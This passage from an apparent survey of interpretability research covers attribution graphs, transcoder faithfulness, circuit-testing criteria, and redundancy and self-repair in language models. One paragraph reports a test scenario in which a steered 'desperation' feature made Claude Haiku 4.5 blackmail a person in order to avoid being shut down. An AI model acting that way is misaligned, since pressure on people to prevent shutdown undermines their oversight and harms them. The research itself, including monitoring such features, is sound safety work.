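where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, both along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. As an invented example, suppose that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error contributes −0.3, the total is 3.2, and "say Austin" takes this value as long as it is above the threshold.

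The errors in the graph are the differences that the researchers added back. Each has its own node, with edges leading out but none leading in, because the CLT doesn't explain where the error came from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers took the absolute value of each edge and rescaled the edges into each node so that they added up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

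$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ covers single edges, $A^2$ covers paths of two edges, and so on. They kept the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removed about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

Finally, they grouped similar features into "supernodes" by hand. When the model turned "The National Digital Analytics Group" into the acronym "NDAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers treated the three as one unit because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. The same steps work with neurons in place of CLT features, and other researchers have since built attribution graphs from components of the weights.

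### From Dallas to Austin

The Dallas question that Arora and colleagues traced through neurons comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who applied attribution graphs to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "say Austin" features. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin". The model therefore seems to work out the state before the city, although the researchers also found a "shortcut" alongside this route.

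They tested the graph by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected Texas. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

A second experiment tested the Texas step more directly. The researchers built another graph for the same question about Oakland and identified its California features. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing features can change an answer just by disrupting the model, but disruption alone is unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers had activated. The Texas features therefore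 explain the original answer in two of the senses described earlier, since the model computes them before the answer and changing them changes the answer.

The model's answers are better evidence than the changes in other features, because the researchers held activations in place up to a chosen layer, which guaranteed that earlier features would change as the graph's direct edges predicted. They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit. But the Dallas example was selected as a success, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Groups at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have since replicated and extended this work, according to an overview by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

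### What one graph leaves out

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and the same behaviour can involve different features on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A researcher who saw a "say during" feature in one graph might wrongly assume that the model always uses it.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives a more extreme example. GPT-2 had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. When the researchers varied the starting year, one feature from the graph contributed only when that year was 1711. Earlier work on the same task had found neurons that compare years more generally.

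Error nodes can hide much of the computation. In the 18-layer model, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, they could trace only 37%. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal, but the researchers couldn't tell what had activated them.

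Freezing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributes to this prediction, but not why the model attended to it, which is the main thing an induction circuit has to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) introduces a way to explain attention patterns by pairs of interacting features and adds the results to the graphs.

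The graphs also contain only active features, although inactive ones can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those features are inactive, so the graph omits part of the explanation.

Grouping features by hand requires judgement. Ameisen and colleagues included a feature in their Michael Jordan group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan", because it was relevant to the prompt they were studying. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later method that uses additional prompts to group features. The paper compares interventions on each group with interventions on the same number of random features from the same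 layers. This control is important because changing many features might alter the answer regardless of what they represent.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Even a graph without errors could describe the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately but compute it differently from the layer.

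Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately, using $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. When 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole list. The layer doesn't treat this list specially, but representing it with one active feature instead of three reduced the sparsity penalty. Olah removed the extra feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs.

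This example has only one layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an analysis from February 2026, argues that CLTs can also leave out whole steps between layers. The researchers built a network by hand to compute whether $a$ differs from $b$ *and* $c$ differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

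The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, then $e = g = 1$ and $i = 1$. If only one pair differs, the sum in the second layer is 1 and $i = 0$.

A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. In the CLT, the inputs therefore produce $i$ directly, whereas in the actual network $i$ depends entirely on the intermediate results. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, kept the two steps separate.

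The reason is the sparsity penalty, which depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to the next layer, the combined length rises to $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. Using a separate feature in the next layer for the second vector would raise the total to 2. The penalty also levels off as the length grows, so writing the second vector from the same feature adds even less to it. Training therefore favours a first-layer feature that writes both vectors, whether or not the network computes them together.

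The researchers found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, but per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also studied how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Per-layer transcoders had features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" in the real licence, and pushed it towards words like "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. The researchers found no matching features in the CLT, whose graph looked like pure memorisation.

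One objection is that a one-step account is harmless if it always gives the right output, and that faithfulness matters only when it affects predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the network takes two steps, so a one-step account is unfaithful even if its outputs are always right. Two people can multiply correctly by different methods, and you can't tell from their answers which method each used.

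We can also use the toy network to answer the objection without rejecting its assumptions. A shortcut could have one feature for each yes combination, such as $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, and give the right answer on all sixteen ordinary inputs. But for $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. They also respond differently to interventions. Setting $e$ to 0 on a yes input with $e = 1$ changes the network's answer to no but has no effect on the shortcut.

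The evidence from real models is weaker, because nobody knows the correct circuit for the licence. The CLT could be right, and the per-layer transcoders could have added steps that the model doesn't take. The researchers suggested a penalty applied to each layer separately, but in an informal trial on a Qwen 3 model it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. In favour of CLTs, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) argue in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* that methods that treat each layer independently miss computation that spans several. Accuracy alone can't decide between the two types of transcoder, since *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar results when either type replaces the MLP layers of an image model.

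If CLTs tend to skip steps, a step missing from one of their graphs is weak evidence that the network doesn't take it. This is less of a problem for the Dallas result, because the Texas step appeared anyway and the swap to California confirmed it in the original model. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues found that influence in the graph predicted fairly well how strongly ablating one feature would affect another (a rank correlation of 0.72). They also found that predictions became much less accurate many layers after an intervention.

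### Using circuits to interpret features

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, but these texts may not reveal what the feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business competition but promotes words about war. Its role, in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", becomes clear only when the activating texts and the promoted words are considered together. Across several language models, descriptions based on activating texts were better at predicting what would activate a feature, and descriptions based on outputs were generally better at identifying the effects of steering it. Combining the two usually worked best.

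Even in arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they relied on example texts. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they took it to represent sums ending in 5 because a 5 followed it in the examples. In Goodfire's replication, one feature's direct effect on the output was mainly to promote years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, although its top examples suggested that it picked out the latest year in a passage.

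A feature can also influence the output through later features, which neither kind of description covers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both seem to mean "green". Both are active at the same token and in similar layers when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Their top examples are alike, and both directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

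To see the difference, the researchers looked at which later features each one feeds. They couldn't simply use the weights between features, because many large weights connect features that are never active together. They used a measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), which adjusts the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how active they are together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

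The fraction is the average activation of $i$, weighted towards tokens where $j$ is strongly active. If $i$ and $j$ are never active together, the result is zero, however large the weight. If $i$ has an activation of 4 whenever $j$ is active, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.4.

The feature that had changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second feature was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. The researchers therefore asked for the hex code of green and suppressed the second feature, which changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). So the second feature affects the answer to one question about green but not the other. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the feature's connections led to a prediction about which question it would affect, and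 that prediction could have failed.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. The normalised rank is 0 if it puts the correct feature first and 1 if it puts it last, so random ordering would average 0.5:

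| Information about each feature | Normalised rank of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Top activating texts | 0.457 |
| Texts and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The activating texts alone were barely better than guessing. The downstream features helped more than the promoted tokens, but only modestly. In a group of four, the correct feature would move from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1. The test used only ten groups, chosen because their features looked alike, so the results give little idea of how much the method would help with ordinary features.

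Goel and colleagues also used the method on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant finds out that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the similar-looking candidates had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Of these features, only that one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. The result is useful for deciding which features to monitor, but it is a single case and doesn't show that the feature would cause blackmail without steering.

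Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that TWERA's results often differ greatly from the underlying weights and so depend on the texts used to measure joint activity. TWERA also misses suppression when one feature always prevents another from becoming active, because the two are never active together and their connection gets a score of zero.

### Is the explanation circular?

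Features are the parts of a circuit, but these studies use circuits to determine what the features do. If researchers label a feature "say green" because it feeds features that promote the word "green", they explain very little by saying that the model answered "Green" because a "say green" feature was active. "Zoom In" had a similar problem with its curve detectors.

Someone who thinks features come first can reply that training a transcoder fixes each feature's vectors before anyone draws a graph. Suppressing the first green feature would change "Green" to "Red" whatever label researchers gave it. On this view, a feature's identity doesn't depend on its label, so its identity isn't circular. But researchers still needed the connections to find out what the two green features did. The list of features also depends on the size and type of the transcoder, so it isn't a neutral starting point.

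The opposite view is that roles come first. On this view, the model outputs "Austin" because something represents the state and passes it on to whatever selects the city, and which features do this is a detail. Researchers group features into supernodes by their role on a prompt, which fits this view, as does the finding that no single feature was active for every "during". However, researchers can't test a role until they have found something that fills it. To get "Sacramento", for example, they had to activate particular California features.

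A feature can also have more than one role. Golimblevskaia and colleagues clustered the texts that activate a feature by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation. They found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B and 4.5 in layer 7. If roles defined features, many features in layer 7 would each count as several. The exact number is uncertain because some clusters seem to be parts of larger circuits and the result depends on the clustering settings.

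A third possibility is that researchers settle features and roles together by repeated revision. They start with rough labels, build a graph, predict the effect of an intervention and correct the labels if the prediction fails. Ameisen and colleagues hope for a similar cycle on a larger scale, in which discoveries about particular circuits lead to better methods for finding features.

The revision can start from the input and output tokens, because their meaning doesn't depend on any feature. Ameisen and colleagues found features easiest to label when they respond to specific tokens, as many in early layers do, or promote specific tokens, as many in late layers do. Golimblevskaia and colleagues worked forward from the input tokens, using the descriptions of earlier features to propose descriptions of later ones, and then ran the model to check them. This gave validated descriptions for 58.8%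 of the features they examined in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the success rate was lower in the middle layers, where labels depend more on context and on other features.

Repeated revision best describes how this research works, but it can still end in a consistent set of wrong labels. For example, the two types of transcoder gave coherent but incompatible accounts of the licence. A label needs support from a prediction that wasn't used to choose it, like the blue hex code or "Sacramento". With such tests, features and circuits can explain each other without circularity, because they explain different things. Features are the parts that explain how a circuit works, and the circuit explains what each feature contributes to the behaviour. Features therefore have priority when we explain a whole by its parts, but not when we explain what a feature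 does.

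## Testing whether a circuit explains a behaviour

Proposing a circuit for a behaviour means claiming that a small part of the network produces it. Researchers test such claims by first removing everything outside the circuit to see whether the behaviour survives. They then remove the circuit itself to see whether the behaviour disappears, and finally remove pieces of the circuit to see whether the rest of it reacts as the full network would to the same removal.

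### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a circuit in GPT-2 small that later researchers have retested many times. The task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the park, John handed a ball to", where the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

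Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, which replaces what a head sends along chosen routes with what it would send on another sentence, here one with three unrelated names. This separates heads that affect the output directly from heads that act through later ones. They first found the heads that write the name, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The result was 26 heads of seven kinds:

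| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and records its position |
| Previous-token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | Uses that information to do the same job as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for "subject") | Carries the result to the end of the sentence and steers the name movers away from "John" |
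| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Also attends to names, but lowers their logits |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name when the name movers have been ablated |

The researchers also tested what information the heads pass to each other. Changing the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position reduced the preference by less than 8% as much. So these heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John".

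### Four tests

Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference between the two names when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit $C$. As before, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ the fully ablated one, while $A \setminus B$ means $A$ without $B$. There are four standard tests:

- **Sufficiency**, often called faithfulness: $|m(M) - m(C)|$ should be small, so the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.
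- **Necessity**: $m(M \setminus C)$ should be close to $m(\varnothing)$, so the behaviour disappears without the circuit.
- **Completeness**: $|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit, so the circuit and the model react alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality**: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components in it for which $|m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large, so nothing in the circuit is idle.

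The completeness test detects circuits that are sufficient but leave out a duplicate component. In the "either" network described earlier, a circuit containing only $u$ is sufficient, but removing $u$ from both leaves the circuit with no output while the full network still answers correctly. When testing minimality, researchers may remove other components first, because a duplicate can hide the effect of removing the component being tested.

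The indirect-object circuit did well on sufficiency, keeping 87% of the model's performance, with a logit difference 0.46 below the model's. However, a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads was about as sufficient. Completeness was harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model changed similarly. But when they searched step by step for the subsets whose removal produced the largest gaps between the two, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. It passed the minimality test, which required only that each component have an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

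Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three stricter statistical tests to the same indirect-object circuit. To pass the first, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time. For the second, the score of the network without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's score. For the third, removing an edge from the circuit should affect performance more than removing one from a random path added to it. Circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand passed all three tests, while the indirect-object circuit failed all three. About 20% of its edges could be removed with little loss of performance. The circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it was more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the model.

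The results also depend on how researchers remove the circuit. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, replacing the entire model's activations with those from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. A large drop in performance is therefore poor evidence on its own that a circuit is good. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with tests of sufficiency. Many researchers select particular connections for a circuit but then keep every outgoing connection of the components involved when they test it. On a copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

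These tests all concern which parts belong to the circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested their account of what the parts do. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so extra text alone was not the cause. The researchers acknowledge that somebody could have made this simple prediction without the circuit. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first are ablated.

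### Recurrence and specificity

A circuit can pass the standard tests and still explain little about a particular behaviour. Removing a computer's power supply would stop every program, but the power supply doesn't explain how any one program works. Li and Subramani (2026) therefore asked, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether they matter more for that task than for others.

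The researchers used six tasks: addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, indirect-object identification, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard versions of a set of science exam questions. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. They did this first with coarse units (attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which they call components) and separately with individual MLP neurons.

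They also used two scoring methods, RelP and EAP-IG. Arora and colleagues had used RelP to find neuron circuits. EAP-IG scores a unit by multiplying the change in its activation between the original and an altered prompt by the average gradient of the answer's log-probability at several points between the two prompts.

The circuit $S$ for a whole task contains the units that appear in at least half of the individual circuits $C_i$. Reuse is the average share of an individual circuit that $S$ covers:

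$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure necessity, Li and Subramani had to deal with the fact that removing a large part of a network does damage regardless of what the part does. As a control for this lost capacity, they removed a random set $R$ from outside the circuit, with the same number of units and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They then computed

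$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(M \setminus R) - \text{acc}(M \setminus S)}{\text{acc}(M)}$$

where acc is accuracy on new examples. Suppose that a model scores 90%, falls to 75% without the random set and falls to 30% without the circuit. The necessity is $(75 - 30)/90 = 0.5$, and the first 15 points of damage don't count in the circuit's favour.

The specificity gap for a task is the drop in accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. The results were:

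| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The same components recur from example to example, but removing another task's circuit does about as much harm as removing the task's own. Neurons recur less, but removing the task's own neuron circuit does more harm than removing another task's. Both findings held when the researchers set ablated units to an average instead of zero.

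Part of the result for components follows from the size of the units. In Gemma 2 2B, an individual circuit has 24 of the 234 components. For every task, the circuits found with EAP-IG include on average at least 20 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Circuits that contain most of the MLP blocks are bound to recur and overlap. The control also can't work as intended here, because too few MLP blocks are left outside the circuit to match those inside. However, the specificity gap doesn't use the control, and with EAP-IG it was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain many more heads.

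Li and Subramani also tested the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing these usually hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on their own. The exception was addition, where removing them took away 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

Low reuse of neurons could mean that the model solves each example in a different way, or that it follows one procedure with different contents. Results on indirect-object identification suggest the second reading. Removing the neurons that recurred across examples left accuracy unchanged, as did removing the recurring SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. However, removing the SAE features that mattered on each example sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select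 the name differ between examples. If so, a list of the units that most examples share would omit the step that produces the answer. In general, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they did not avoid the trade-off between specificity and consistency.

The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A researcher who says that a component belongs to "the circuit" for a task may therefore be reporting a property of the scoring method.

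### When one behaviour turns out to be several

So far the behaviour has been fixed and only the circuit has been in question. But researchers define a behaviour by writing a dataset, and the usual methods then average over all its examples and return one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this procedure can hide a mixture. They combined addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which a model reads that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, and then has to name what box D contains. Then they searched Llama 3.1 8B for a single circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means that a circuit matches the full model:

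| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit isn't a shared mechanism, although it looks better than either single-task circuit. Only 28% of its edges appeared in both single-task circuits, while 70% appeared in just one. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful and still contain two mechanisms.

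Nobody would mistake addition and entity binding for one behaviour, so the more important question is whether the same thing happens within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks that changed the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. For example, they added a third person to the indirect-object sentences, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others that differed in one respect. A circuit failed if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

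| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

In 93 of the 136 pairs, at least one circuit failed on the other variant. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. In that task, the object's position in the list made a large difference. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

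Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method identifies the signals that make an attention head attend where it does. On the indirect-object task, the circuits fell into clusters, which depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on finer details of wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which the researchers interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. So a circuit drawn as a list of heads can look like one mechanism even when the signals between the heads show several.

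Differences between circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same, copying a word from earlier in a random sequence, and varied only how common the words were. Circuits for words of similar frequency shared slightly more edges than circuits for words of different frequencies. But when the researchers added the edges found for only one frequency range to the edges common to all, the added edges improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81–97% as much as on the range they came from. This suggests that the models copy rare and common words in a similar way. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that had learned to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another.

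The 86 pairs in which only one circuit transferred are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a difference in circuit size may explain them. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. They attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits and found no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues say that one mechanism may contain the other when only one circuit transfers, and treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence. Those seven include variants of the indirect-object task in all three models.

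The proposed remedy is to cluster the examples by which edges matter to each one, then find a circuit for every cluster. The clusters mostly separated the two variants in all seven of the strongest pairs. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two when the examples were split at random. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split, so it can suggest where a behaviour divides but can't confirm it.

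These findings complicate the idea that we can identify a behaviour without studying the circuits that explain it. One of the indirect-object variants reads "John was given a drink by", and the answer is still "Mary". This is a different task grammatically, because Mary is now the giver, but it is the same task under the rule "output the name that occurs once". The model's outputs don't determine which description is right, but evidence about its circuits can help. In this respect, circuits have some priority over behaviours, because they help to determine which outputs count as one behaviour.

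If researchers split a behaviour whenever they find two circuits for it, "one behaviour, one circuit" becomes true by definition. A proposed division, like a feature's label, needs support from an independent prediction, such as which new sentences the model will get wrong. However researchers group outputs, a circuit still has to explain each one.

### General-purpose machinery

Li and Subramani defend coarse circuits. They argue that low specificity is a failure only if tasks ought to have separate circuits, and that training may produce components that serve many tasks. Such reuse could help a model generalise by letting it apply the same operations for finding and copying information to new problems. Earlier work found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. On this view, researchers should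 explain the shared components in their own right.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attends to whatever matters for the task, giving 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in indirect-object sentences. This second head plausibly has a general-purpose role, and ablating it would harm several tasks for the same reason.

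If this is right, coarse circuits can explain how a model is able to do many tasks, but not what distinguishes one task from another. The evidence is preliminary. Nobody has established what the 14 MLP blocks contribute. An MLP block could appear in every circuit without doing the same thing each time. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and the neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, so the tasks may share a block but use different parts of it.

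## When several circuits produce the same behaviour

Two very different circuits can both pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity. If a network has several ways of producing a behaviour, removing one may change little, and it is unclear which circuit explains the behaviour.

### Components that compensate for each other

The first evidence came from the indirect-object circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, backup heads that had been largely inactive began to copy it instead. They suspected the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours networks that can work without any one part.

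McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose some of their input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those cut off. In the middle layers, where compensation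 was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Some of this compensation didn't involve a replacement. Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, and they lower it less when an earlier layer has stopped raising it. McGrath and colleagues separate the two cases with a toy network in which $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

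In the self-repair version, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. In the erasure version, $f = -x$. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both versions, at $u$ in the first and at 0 in the second. So if ablating a component has no effect, that component may normally supply the whole output, or a later component may always cancel its contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured

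$$\text{self-repair} = \text{change in logit} - \text{change in direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Researchers found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

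Part of the repair is a side effect of rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and if rescaling then increases this by 2%, the result is 9.69. The measured drop is therefore 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

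The backup heads seem to be real substitutes. They copy names in ordinary text, and they start copying them on the indirect-object task when researchers give them the input that the main name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backup heads usually stay inactive because earlier heads have already copied the name. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such substitutes, although the evidence is anecdotal.

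Ablation can therefore understate what a component contributes in the intact network. Rushing and Nanda don't think this ruins the search for circuits, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. A borderline component could still fall below the threshold and be wrongly left out of the circuit.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report a stronger form of redundancy, in which several circuits for the same task are active in the normal model, rather than one becoming active only when another fails.

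Their search gives each of the roughly 32,500 connections in GPT-2 small an adjustable switch. It then trains the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. Once it has found a circuit $R$, it looks for another by minimising

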